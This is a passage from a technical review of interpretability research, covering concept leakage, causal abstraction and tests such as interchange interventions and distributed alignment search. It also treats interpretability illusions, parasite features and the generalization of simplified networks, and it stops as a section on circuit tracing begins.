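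Rounding scores to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets whose concepts contained no information about the output. Models with graded scores still achieved high accuracy, and rounding the scores brought it down to about 50%, where it should be. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot of information about the images, because ten concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of input.

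### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not detect leakage, as the late-payment table shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how much the predicted score and the true concept reveal about the output:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ is the true concept and y is the correct output. H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the output, and I is the number of those bits that the concept supplies. In the late-payment example, identifying one of four equally common risk scores takes 2 bits. The true card concept supplies 1 bit and the leaky score supplies 2, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much concepts reveal about each other.

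Parisini and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of models that looked equally good. In one pair, both models predicted every concept and every output correctly for images of simple three-dimensional shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage measures revealed this difference without any replacement. Across eight test settings, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

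Leakage increased when training put too little weight on the concepts, when relevant concepts were missing, or when scores could take more values than the concepts they represented. It also tended to increase when the final step was too simple for the task. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) addresses this last cause. If the final step is a weighted sum but the true relationship is not, correlated concepts compensate for the mismatch and irrelevant ones can enter the explanation. The proposed model instead uses decision trees to combine the concepts.

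A low leakage score can also mean that a model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an architecture called ECBM. ECBM's CTL is so low because the model predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts. The concept scores therefore don't have to carry extra information, but an explanation based on them would not describe how the model reaches its output.

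### Removing leakage or keeping it

Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check first whether the true concepts are enough to predict the output. If not, and no more concept labels are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counters that concepts are usually incomplete, and that models without leakage are then too inaccurate to be useful.

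On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. Correcting a concept can have almost no effect on a model with so many unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by also penalizing the model during training for wrong outputs when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. With the penalty, correcting concepts improved the model's accuracy. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independently trained model, compared with 2.01 without the penalty. Two training runs of the independently trained model matched each other on 4.45.

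These results suggest that the named concepts play a similar role in both models. They do not show that the concepts account for the output, since the extra 26 points of accuracy came from information outside them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with incomplete concepts, whether it leaks or not. Incomplete concepts cannot fully determine the correct answer, but they do fully determine the model's output, right or wrong, if the model rounds them and uses nothing else. A developer with incomplete concepts therefore has to choose between a model that the concepts explain exactly and a more accurate one that they explain only in part.

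A developer who keeps the extra information in separate numbers, instead of letting it leak into the named scores, can report it as its own entry, like the "unlabelled" entry that de Mijolla and colleagues used.

Developers of language models face the same choice. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model that the company says can trace every piece of text it generates to concepts people understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a bottleneck that splits an activation into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder that neither captures. Its developers tried removing the remainder so that concepts would account for the whole activation by construction. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage, the score leveled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, where guessing would give 0.25. They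 kept the remainder. Removing it would have made the sum of the concepts exact, but part of that sum would still have come from concepts labeled "unknown."

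## When does a grouped cause have one definite effect?

A concept-based explanation often includes a causal claim, such as how far an applicant's risk score would fall if they cleared one kind of late payment. As the earlier example showed, such a claim may have no single correct value. Research on causal abstraction examines when a grouped variable has one definite effect. It covers any causal model, including a trained AI model, whose equations an analyst can run and change.

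### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation computes one variable from others. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call a variable endogenous if an equation determines its value and exogenous if the value comes from outside the model. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. In the late-payment example, the context is whatever led an applicant to pay late or on time, and the equation for the output is score = 10 × cards + 30 × mortgage.

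In such a model, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all other equations unchanged. If an analyst sets "cards" to late, the mortgage entry keeps its value and the score's equation still applies.

### Two routes that must agree

Causal abstraction relates a detailed, low-level model to a simpler, high-level one. A map τ turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model, for instance by counting the kinds of lateness. Beckers and Halpern describe two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level result:

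1. Intervene in the low-level model, compute all its variables, and summarize them with τ.
2. Translate the intervention and the context into high-level terms, and compute the result in the high-level model.

The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if both routes end in the same state:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

M_L(u, i) is the state of the low-level model in context u after intervention i, and M_H gives the corresponding state of the high-level model. The function τ_U translates contexts, and ω translates interventions. The equation has to hold in every context and for every intervention in a chosen set. The map τ must also send at least one low-level state to each high-level state.

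In the late-payment example, no high-level model based on the count can pass. Making an applicant late only on cards and making them late only on the mortgage both translate to setting the count to 1, but the resulting scores differ.

An earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues let researchers choose the translation ω separately from τ, but Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. They take all the low-level states that an intervention leaves possible and use τ to summarize each one. If the results are exactly the states that some high-level intervention would leave possible, ω translates the low-level intervention into that high-level one. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation.

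### Interventions that have to be excluded

Some low-level interventions have no equivalent in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a high-level model that records only the number of yes votes in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total. Setting one vote to "yes" only rules out a total of 0, and no high-level intervention does that.

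Some high-level interventions also have no low-level counterpart. Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, and the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Setting the first number means fixing every pixel in the upper half. But 2,500 of those pixels are also in the left half, so this restricts the second number too. No intervention on the pixels can therefore set the upper count and leave the left count free. Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that set both counts together. Replacing the two counts with a single count for the whole region would remove the problem.

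In a third case, a translation exists but gives the wrong result. The low-level variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass still allows every combination of energies, since velocity and height can vary, so the rule translates "set the mass" as "do nothing." But for an object with a velocity and height of 1, doubling the mass doubles both energies. In the high-level model, "do nothing" would have to both change the energies and leave them unchanged. Beckers and Halpern keep the abstraction by excluding interventions on mass alone and allowing those that set all three variables.

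They call an abstraction "strong" if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart and, for every low-level intervention that has a translation, intervening and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening. A strong abstraction is "constructive" if each high-level variable also summarizes its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables. They expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice. An explanation that sorts the columns of a table under separate headings resembles a constructive abstraction.

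### The abstract invariance condition

Separate groups are not enough, because the analyst also has to decide which values within a group to merge. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, by Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim, gives the requirement a name, the abstract invariance condition. In simplified notation, with f standing for the equations of the variables that depend on the merged ones, it is:

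if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)) for every context u

This condition requires merged values to have the same downstream effects. It is the causal version of the first section's condition for grouping without loss. The map τ also appears on the right because it summarizes the effects before they are compared, so merged values may still differ in effects that the high-level model leaves out.

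Xia and Bareinboim give the example of 100 people voting on a law. If only the number of yes votes decides whether it passes, an analyst can safely group all the ways of getting 60 yes votes. But if the first voter alone decides, grouping by the total combines cases in which the law passes with cases in which it fails.

The condition must hold in every context, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose one insurance plan pays only for theft and another only for fire, and half of all claims are of each kind. Both plans pay half of all claims, but each claim is paid under only one of them. A weaker condition, which the paper credits to Chalupka and colleagues, requires only that the two values lead to the same probabilities, and these plans would meet it.

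Xia and Bareinboim note that people who use abstractions generally assume the condition holds, although they can seldom verify it because they do not know the true equations. Someone explaining an AI model, by contrast, can look for violations by running the model on pairs of inputs with the same concept value. A single pair with different outputs is enough to show a violation.

### Total cholesterol

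A standard example of a violation is total cholesterol. It adds up high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which researchers believe lowers the risk of heart disease, and low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises it. Xia and Bareinboim reduce both to "low" or "high" in a toy model whose percentages are not medical estimates:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 | 10% |
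| Low | High | 1 | 90% |
| High | Low | 1 | 10% |
| High | High | 2 | 10% |

If we set total cholesterol to 1, the result can be either 90% or 10%, and a model that contains only the total cannot give both. A doctor who knew only that a treatment had brought the total to 1 could not tell whether the treatment had helped.

### "Cheap" insurance

Xia and Bareinboim's main example shows that the effect of a merged value can also depend on who is using it. Two companies sell three insurance plans:

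| Plan | Price | Chance that a claim is approved | Share of sales, company 1 | Share of sales, company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 0.9 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Cheap | 0.1 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | Expensive | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" and asks how buying a cheap plan affects approval. At company 1, plan 1 makes up 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of cheap plans, and at company 2 it makes up 20%. If "cheap" means a plan drawn from the company's own mix, the chances of approval are:

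Company 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Company 2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The overall chance is 0.5 when the two companies have equal numbers of customers. It rises to 0.596 in one of the paper's calculations, where company 1 has 70% of the customers. The effect of "cheap" therefore changes with the companies' market shares, even if the terms of every plan stay the same.

The merger also changes the causal diagram. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so someone who knows the plan learns nothing more about approval from the company's name. In the simplified model, a cheap plan has a 74% chance of approval at company 1 and 26% at company 2, so the diagram needs a direct arrow from company to approval. A reader could easily conclude that company 2 treats its customers' claims more harshly, when it treats holders of the same plan as company 1 does.

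Adding the company to the explanation recovers part of the lost detail. By the measure from the first section, price alone explains a third of the variance in approval chances across customers, while price and company together explain 57%.

### Turning the lost detail into randomness

Using each company's own mix is one of several possible ways to interpret "set the plan to cheap":

| Meaning of "set the plan to cheap" | Company 1 | Company 2 |
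|---|---|---|
| Always plan 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always plan 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A draw from all cheap plans sold by both companies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A draw from the company's own cheap plans | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Xia and Bareinboim choose the last option. They consider the first two arbitrary, and they reject the third because it doesn't use the company's name to infer which plan is likely. They also discuss giving each customer the cheap plan they would have bought anyway. That works only for people who would have bought a cheap plan, and after an intervention we usually don't know what someone would have bought.

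The general rule is

P(low-level value = c) = P(c | τ(c) = the chosen high-level value, direct causes)

A high-level intervention becomes a random draw from the matching low-level values, each weighted by how common it is given the merged variable's direct causes. In the example, the plan's only direct cause is the company.

The resulting model, called a "projected abstraction," keeps "cheap" or "expensive" as its visible variable and adds a hidden random variable for the particular cheap plan. The equation for approval uses both variables to reconstruct the plan, then works as it did in the detailed model. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every question in high-level terms, including what would have happened under a different choice. The guarantee depends on treating each high-level intervention as the random draw described above.

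The direct causes may be missing from the data. In a variant of the example, the insurer determines both a customer's hospital and their plan, but the records list only the hospital, not the insurer. Drawing without regard to the insurer would give 0.5 at both hospitals, even though a customer's insurer can be inferred from their hospital. The full rule therefore also accounts for hidden causes that the merged variable shares with other variables.

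Similar rules determine which links to add to the diagram, and Xia and Bareinboim prove that these rules add every necessary link and no others. But the added links can make it impossible to estimate some effects from the available data.

### What an average effect cannot restore

A projected abstraction gives "cheap" a consistent average effect, but it does not show the effect for a particular customer. At company 1, holders of cheap plans have an average approval chance of 74%, but four in five have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. Someone with plan 2 who relied on the average would overestimate their chance by 64 percentage points.

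The same is true of total cholesterol. In the toy model, the two ways of reaching a total of 1 are equally common regardless of diet, so the projected effect of setting the total to 1 is a 50% risk. The true risk is 90% for half of these people and 10% for the other half.

The average is also valid only if the current mix persists. If a regulator banned expensive plans, for example, company 1 could respond by selling more of plan 2, and 0.74 would no longer apply.

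### Tests with images

Xia and Bareinboim tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. In the first experiment, each image was red or blue and light or dark. Odd digits were red and even digits were blue 90% of the time. Blue images were light 70% of the time, and red ones 30%. Each image also had a color label, which was wrong 10% of the time. The simplified models kept the digit, the label and whether the image was light or dark, but dropped the color.

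The task was to estimate how often the label would be "red" if an image of a 0 were set to light. Under the rule for projected abstractions, these percentages give about 14%. For an odd digit, they would give about 74%, because light odd digits are still mostly red. A model needs a link from digit to label to represent this difference.

The researchers trained three neural networks, repeating the experiment ten times. The simplified network without that link did not learn the correct answer, however much data it received. The simplified network with the link improved with more data, as did a network trained on the full images. The full-image network made larger errors, which the researchers attribute to its having to model more quantities. Dropping detail can therefore make an average effect easier to estimate, provided the diagram accounts for what is missing.

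In the second experiment, the model had to generate images. Each digit had its own usual color, which it took 90% of the time, and each image consisted of 64 × 64 pixels with three color values, or 12,288 numbers. Xia and Bareinboim asked for three kinds of image:

- Images in which the digit happens to be 0, which are mostly red.
- Images in which the digit has been set to 0, which should come in all colors.
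- Images that were originally a 5 but would have been a 0, which should mostly have the cyan color of the 5s.

An earlier method handled all three reasonably well when it compressed each image to 16 numbers, but it failed when limited to a single yes-or-no value. The projected method produced good images even from that one value. In another test with 1 to 256 yes-or-no values, the earlier method's images improved gradually as the number of values increased, while the projected method's were good throughout.

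One yes-or-no value cannot hold a whole image. Xia and Bareinboim explain that if an image takes 100 bits to describe and the summary keeps 10, their method draws the other 90 at random. The digit and color also remained in the model as separate variables, so the method mainly had to generate the handwriting. The result is a plausible image of the right kind, but not the original.

### Measuring abstraction error

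An abstraction can also be useful when the two routes only nearly agree. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the usual case in real settings and left a theory of approximate abstraction to later work. The basic idea is to measure how far apart the two routes' results are for each intervention, then take the average or maximum over a set of interventions.

Suppose two high-level models of the insurance example both give expensive plans a 0.9 chance of approval. The first gives cheap plans a chance of 0.5, and the second gives them 0.9. Their errors are:

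| Low-level interventions tested | First model ("cheap" = 0.5) | Second model ("cheap" = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Set plan 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Set plan 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Set plan 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Maximum of all three | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average of plans 1 and 3 only | 0.2 | 0 |

The two models have the same average error, but the first has a smaller maximum error, and the second shows no error unless plan 2 is tested. No model can have a maximum error below 0.4, because no single number for "cheap" can be closer than that to both 0.9 and 0.1. In general, if two interventions share a translation, the maximum error is at least half the distance between their effects.

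A projected abstraction has no error if the test interventions are random draws from each company's mix. When tested on individual plans at company 1, it has an error of 0.16 for plan 1 and 0.64 for plan 2. The first test is enough for someone forecasting total payouts under the current mix, but a customer choosing between two cheap plans needs the second. Researchers who test simplified accounts of neural networks must make the same choice of interventions.

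### Which interventions count?

Under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, unrelated models can count as transformations of each other if too few interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe two models, one where a second variable copies the first and one where the two variables are independent. The first model allows only interventions that set the first variable, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. The two variables therefore always match after an intervention, so each model counts as a transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link. Deriving ω from τ rules this out.

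When the interventions are actions in the world, someone also has to decide which actions count as setting the variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a variable such as "had cataract surgery" covers operations by different doctors with different equipment. If an action counts only when its result matches the model's prediction, no experiment can prove the model wrong. For example, a researcher could claim that raising total cholesterol always raises the risk of heart disease, and dismiss every diet that raised total cholesterol by raising HDL, but didn't raise the risk, as "not really an intervention on total cholesterol."

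Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. It follows from four rules that each seem reasonable:

- An action that has the predicted effect of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
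- An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count as an intervention.

To make a model testable, a researcher has to give up at least one of these rules. They can drop the first and count only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an example in which experiments, read this way, refute a causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease.

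A summary can pass such tests and still be uninformative. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a variable that is always 0 has a valid causal model, because no action ever changes it.

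## How is a simplified account of a network tested, and does it hold on new inputs?

If a neural network follows a simple algorithm, intervening on the network should have the same effect as intervening on the algorithm. Researchers can check this directly because they can record and change any activation. Finding the activations that correspond to each variable in the algorithm is harder, and a search for them can produce a good match even when the network does not follow the algorithm.

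### Swapping activations between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. Their hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and then adds c. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a location in the network that might hold a + b.
2. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at that location.
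3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at that location with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With a + b set to 9 and c still 3, the algorithm gives 12.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. Under the hypothesis, 4 + 5 and 6 + 3 are interchangeable, so swapping in an activation recorded on (6, 3, 0) should also give 12. If the two outputs differ, the location holds more than the sum, and later steps use the extra information.

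Interchange intervention accuracy summarizes many such tests. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The table shows the results for five imaginary networks, with accuracy calculated as if all digits from 0 to 9 were equally common.

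| What the location holds | Output after inserting (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting (6, 3, 0) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum a + b | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| a and b separately, which later steps add | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Only a | 9 | 11 | 10% |
| The total a + b + c, which later steps copy | 15 | 9 | 10% |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6.7% |

The second network passes even though it has not yet added a and b at that location. A perfect score therefore shows that later steps treat all pairs with the same sum alike, but it does not show that the network has already computed the sum. The last network scores above zero because two random pairs of digits sometimes have the same sum. On tasks with yes-or-no answers, an irrelevant location can score about 50%.

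Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time and partly followed the algorithm that had generated the correct answers. The second was right 46% of the time and showed no sign of following that algorithm. An older method, probing, trains a separate model to predict a variable from the activations. A probe can predict the variable even if the network never uses that information, whereas a swap changes the output only if later steps use what was changed.

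### Variables spread across neurons

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, deals with this by learning an invertible map φ that expresses the activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(original activation), with the chosen coordinates taken from the other run)

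*Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this a distributed interchange intervention. Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The map φ loses no information because it has an inverse. The researcher groups different inputs together only afterwards, by reading a single value, such as "the sum is 9," from the chosen coordinates.

The original form of DAS allows only rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes its use on a network that takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find these intermediate answers in any set of neurons, but found them after a rotation.

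### The flexible-map objection

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, it can align any algorithm for a task with any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
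- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because φ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose the addition network never computes a + b. As long as a layer still distinguishes all inputs, φ can calculate a + b from the activation, put it in one coordinate and keep everything else in the others. After a swap, φ⁻¹ only has to return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

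Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable, though not universal. They prove that the second condition almost always holds for untrained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

Their experiments suggest that the problem does not depend on the network solving the task. In the first, they trained a small network to compare pairs of objects. Accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a neural network as φ. The drop with linear maps therefore need not mean that the intermediate answers were gone. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. But no map scored much above 50% for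 an algorithm that copies the first object, probably because even the neural network used as φ was not powerful enough.

The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana." The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. A flexible φ still aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect when the models' weights were random.

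The largest of these models began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map φ achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, though this result makes it tempting to do so.

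The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In the Pythia experiments, the learned maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the names were also new. A map that only fits its training examples can therefore fail on different inputs, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that testing on such inputs should play a crucial role.

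### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps φ, and say the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. They argue that prediction and generalization are the most useful guides to this choice. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar issue earlier in philosophy, arguing that if any mapping between physical states and steps of a computation is allowed, saying that an object performs a computation becomes trivial.

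Another argument for linear maps is practical. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues disagree with them about what counts as nonlinear. Both papers cite research on language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues call a nonlinear representation and Geiger, Harding and Icard call a linear one with several dimensions.

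### Can a swap create a new pathway?

Even a linear map can find a match that does not reflect how a network normally works. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can produce the expected output through parts of the network that have no effect in a normal run. They called this an "interpretability illusion." Wu and colleagues discuss their toy example, a network that copies its input x using three hidden units:

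| Unit | Activation | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Normally, only unit 3 affects the output. Unit 1 carries the input but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 has a connection but is always 0. For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher swaps in the state for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The swap splits the difference of 4 in unit 1 equally between the two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although unit 3 has not changed.

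To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that does not. They call the original result an illusion if a swap along the first part alone has a much smaller effect than a swap along the whole direction.

Wu and colleagues object that this test also rejects genuine explanations. Activations normally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a genuine variable's direction will usually have an ignored part too. For example, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the input, but when Wu and colleagues apply the test to it, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

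This counterexample depends on the length of the direction used in the swap. The formula for swaps assumes a length of 1, but Wu and colleagues use the second part at its original, shorter length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, removes the illusion. The output is then 5 for both unit 3 and the combination of units 1 and 2, so the test rejects neither. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling but write that it would make the illusion look even larger. The general point about ignored directions does not depend on this example.

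The two groups also disagree about evidence from GPT-2, a language model that Makelov and colleagues tested on a similar task with names:

- **Size of the effect.** In the layers where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 solved the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find anything. They reached 70% when they swapped the layer's full output instead.
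- **How to measure it.** Makelov and colleagues measured how far a swap narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Wu and colleagues point out that lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves this gap without changing the answer.
- **Which part causes it.** Makelov and colleagues found that the ignored part of a direction separated two groups of sentences more clearly than the other part, and concluded that it drove the effect. Wu and colleagues reply that such correlations cannot establish a cause.
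- **Generalization.** In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably fail on other facts.

Whether the toy result is an illusion depends on what the researcher claims. The swap shows a way to control the output, but not how the network normally copies its input, because no input produces the activations (3, 2, 1). The two sides of the dispute also overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

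### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of the problem in larger models. When one direction in the activations separates inputs by some property and another changes the output, a linear map can join the two even if the model never uses the first to set the second. The researchers call the result a parasite feature and prove that a suitable map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough.

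Researchers first tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model should not contain this link. But a map trained on Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, produced a strong effect on sentences outside its training data. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

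The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. If so, inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that controlled the answer.

The researchers then removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs of coordinates. The model therefore hardly seems to need the supposed carry variable for addition. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model may also record the carry in a nonlinear form that the map could not find.

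A second check is to move activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and record the output at each. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each normal input already lies in the region that produces its output. In the addition example, inputs with and without a carry all lay in a region where the answer did not change, and the answers that were 10 too high or too low appeared only outside that region.

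### Simplified versions on new inputs

Researchers can also simplify part of a network, run the simplified version and compare its outputs with the original's. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, which first appeared in 2023, did this with small transformers. They simplified attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier symbol influences the current one. Each position has a list of numbers called a query, which the network compares with similar lists, called keys, at earlier positions. The researchers tried three simplifications:

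- **Fewer dimensions:** keep only the directions in which keys and queries vary most.
- **Clustering:** replace each key or query with the center of the nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention:** give all the attention to the best-matching key.

The first two merge different keys and queries, and the researchers chose the directions and clusters using training data. One-hot attention needs no data.

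In the main experiment, a two-layer network learned to close brackets. It trained on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. On new sequences, it closed brackets perfectly when the arrangement was familiar, almost perfectly when the arrangement was new, and about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

Reducing the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four left nearly all predictions unchanged for familiar arrangements but changed predictions much more often for new ones. A version with eight dimensions also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded, so someone who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated the network.

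The errors suggest a reason. To close a bracket, the network has to find the most recent open bracket at the same depth. The main directions clearly separated odd depths from even ones but preserved less of the exact depth. The simplified network therefore often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one.

One-hot attention had the opposite effect. The one-hot version matched the original network closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over other brackets. Someone who studied the one-hot version would have overestimated how well the original generalizes.

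Friedman and colleagues also tested networks that predict the next character of computer code or translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. They reduced the dimensions of one attention component at a time, and for the instructions they also tried clustering:

| Training data | New inputs | Agreement with the original, compared with familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Java code | JavaScript, PHP and Go code | Lower |
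| Java code | Java code with deeper nesting | No clear difference |
| Instructions | New combinations with the verb "jump" | No clear difference |
| Instructions | Longer sequences | Slightly lower |

In the code experiment, the drop was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component that seemed to copy such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other languages. The drop was smaller for spaces and keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters.

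Part of the problem may be that the researchers chose the directions and clusters using familiar data. The loss depends on the inputs, as with the late-payment rule that worked only when both kinds of lateness occurred together. Including new kinds of input when choosing the directions and clusters might help, but a direction can vary little and still matter on unfamiliar inputs.

The code networks had only four layers, and Friedman and colleagues call for tests on larger language models. Some evidence suggests that an account of a larger model can hold on new inputs. Wu and colleagues cite their earlier study of Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, which matched the model to an algorithm for a simple reasoning task. The algorithm still had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 85% outside the conditions used to find the match. That study tested a few variables in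 one task. Friedman and colleagues compared the predictions of whole networks, but they simplified only one component at a time and expect that simplifying several at once could produce larger differences.

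## What is lost when features inside a language model are grouped and named?

Friedman and colleagues simplified one component of a small network at a time. Circuit tracing simplifies most of a language model at once, though only for one prompt. It produces a diagram of the steps behind a single output word, with a handful of named boxes and arrows between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An analyst reaches the diagram in five steps:

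1. Rewrite the model's activations as a small number of active learned features, plus an error term.
2. Build a replacement model that computes with these features.
3. Prune the graph of features by deleting those with little influence on the output.
4. Merge the remaining features into groups called supernodes.
5. Give each supernode a short name.

Every step discards something. Researchers have measured the loss in the first three steps much more thoroughly than in the last two.

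### Learned features and the error term

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token using units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

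To get more readable units, researchers train a second network to describe the activations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give its general form:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

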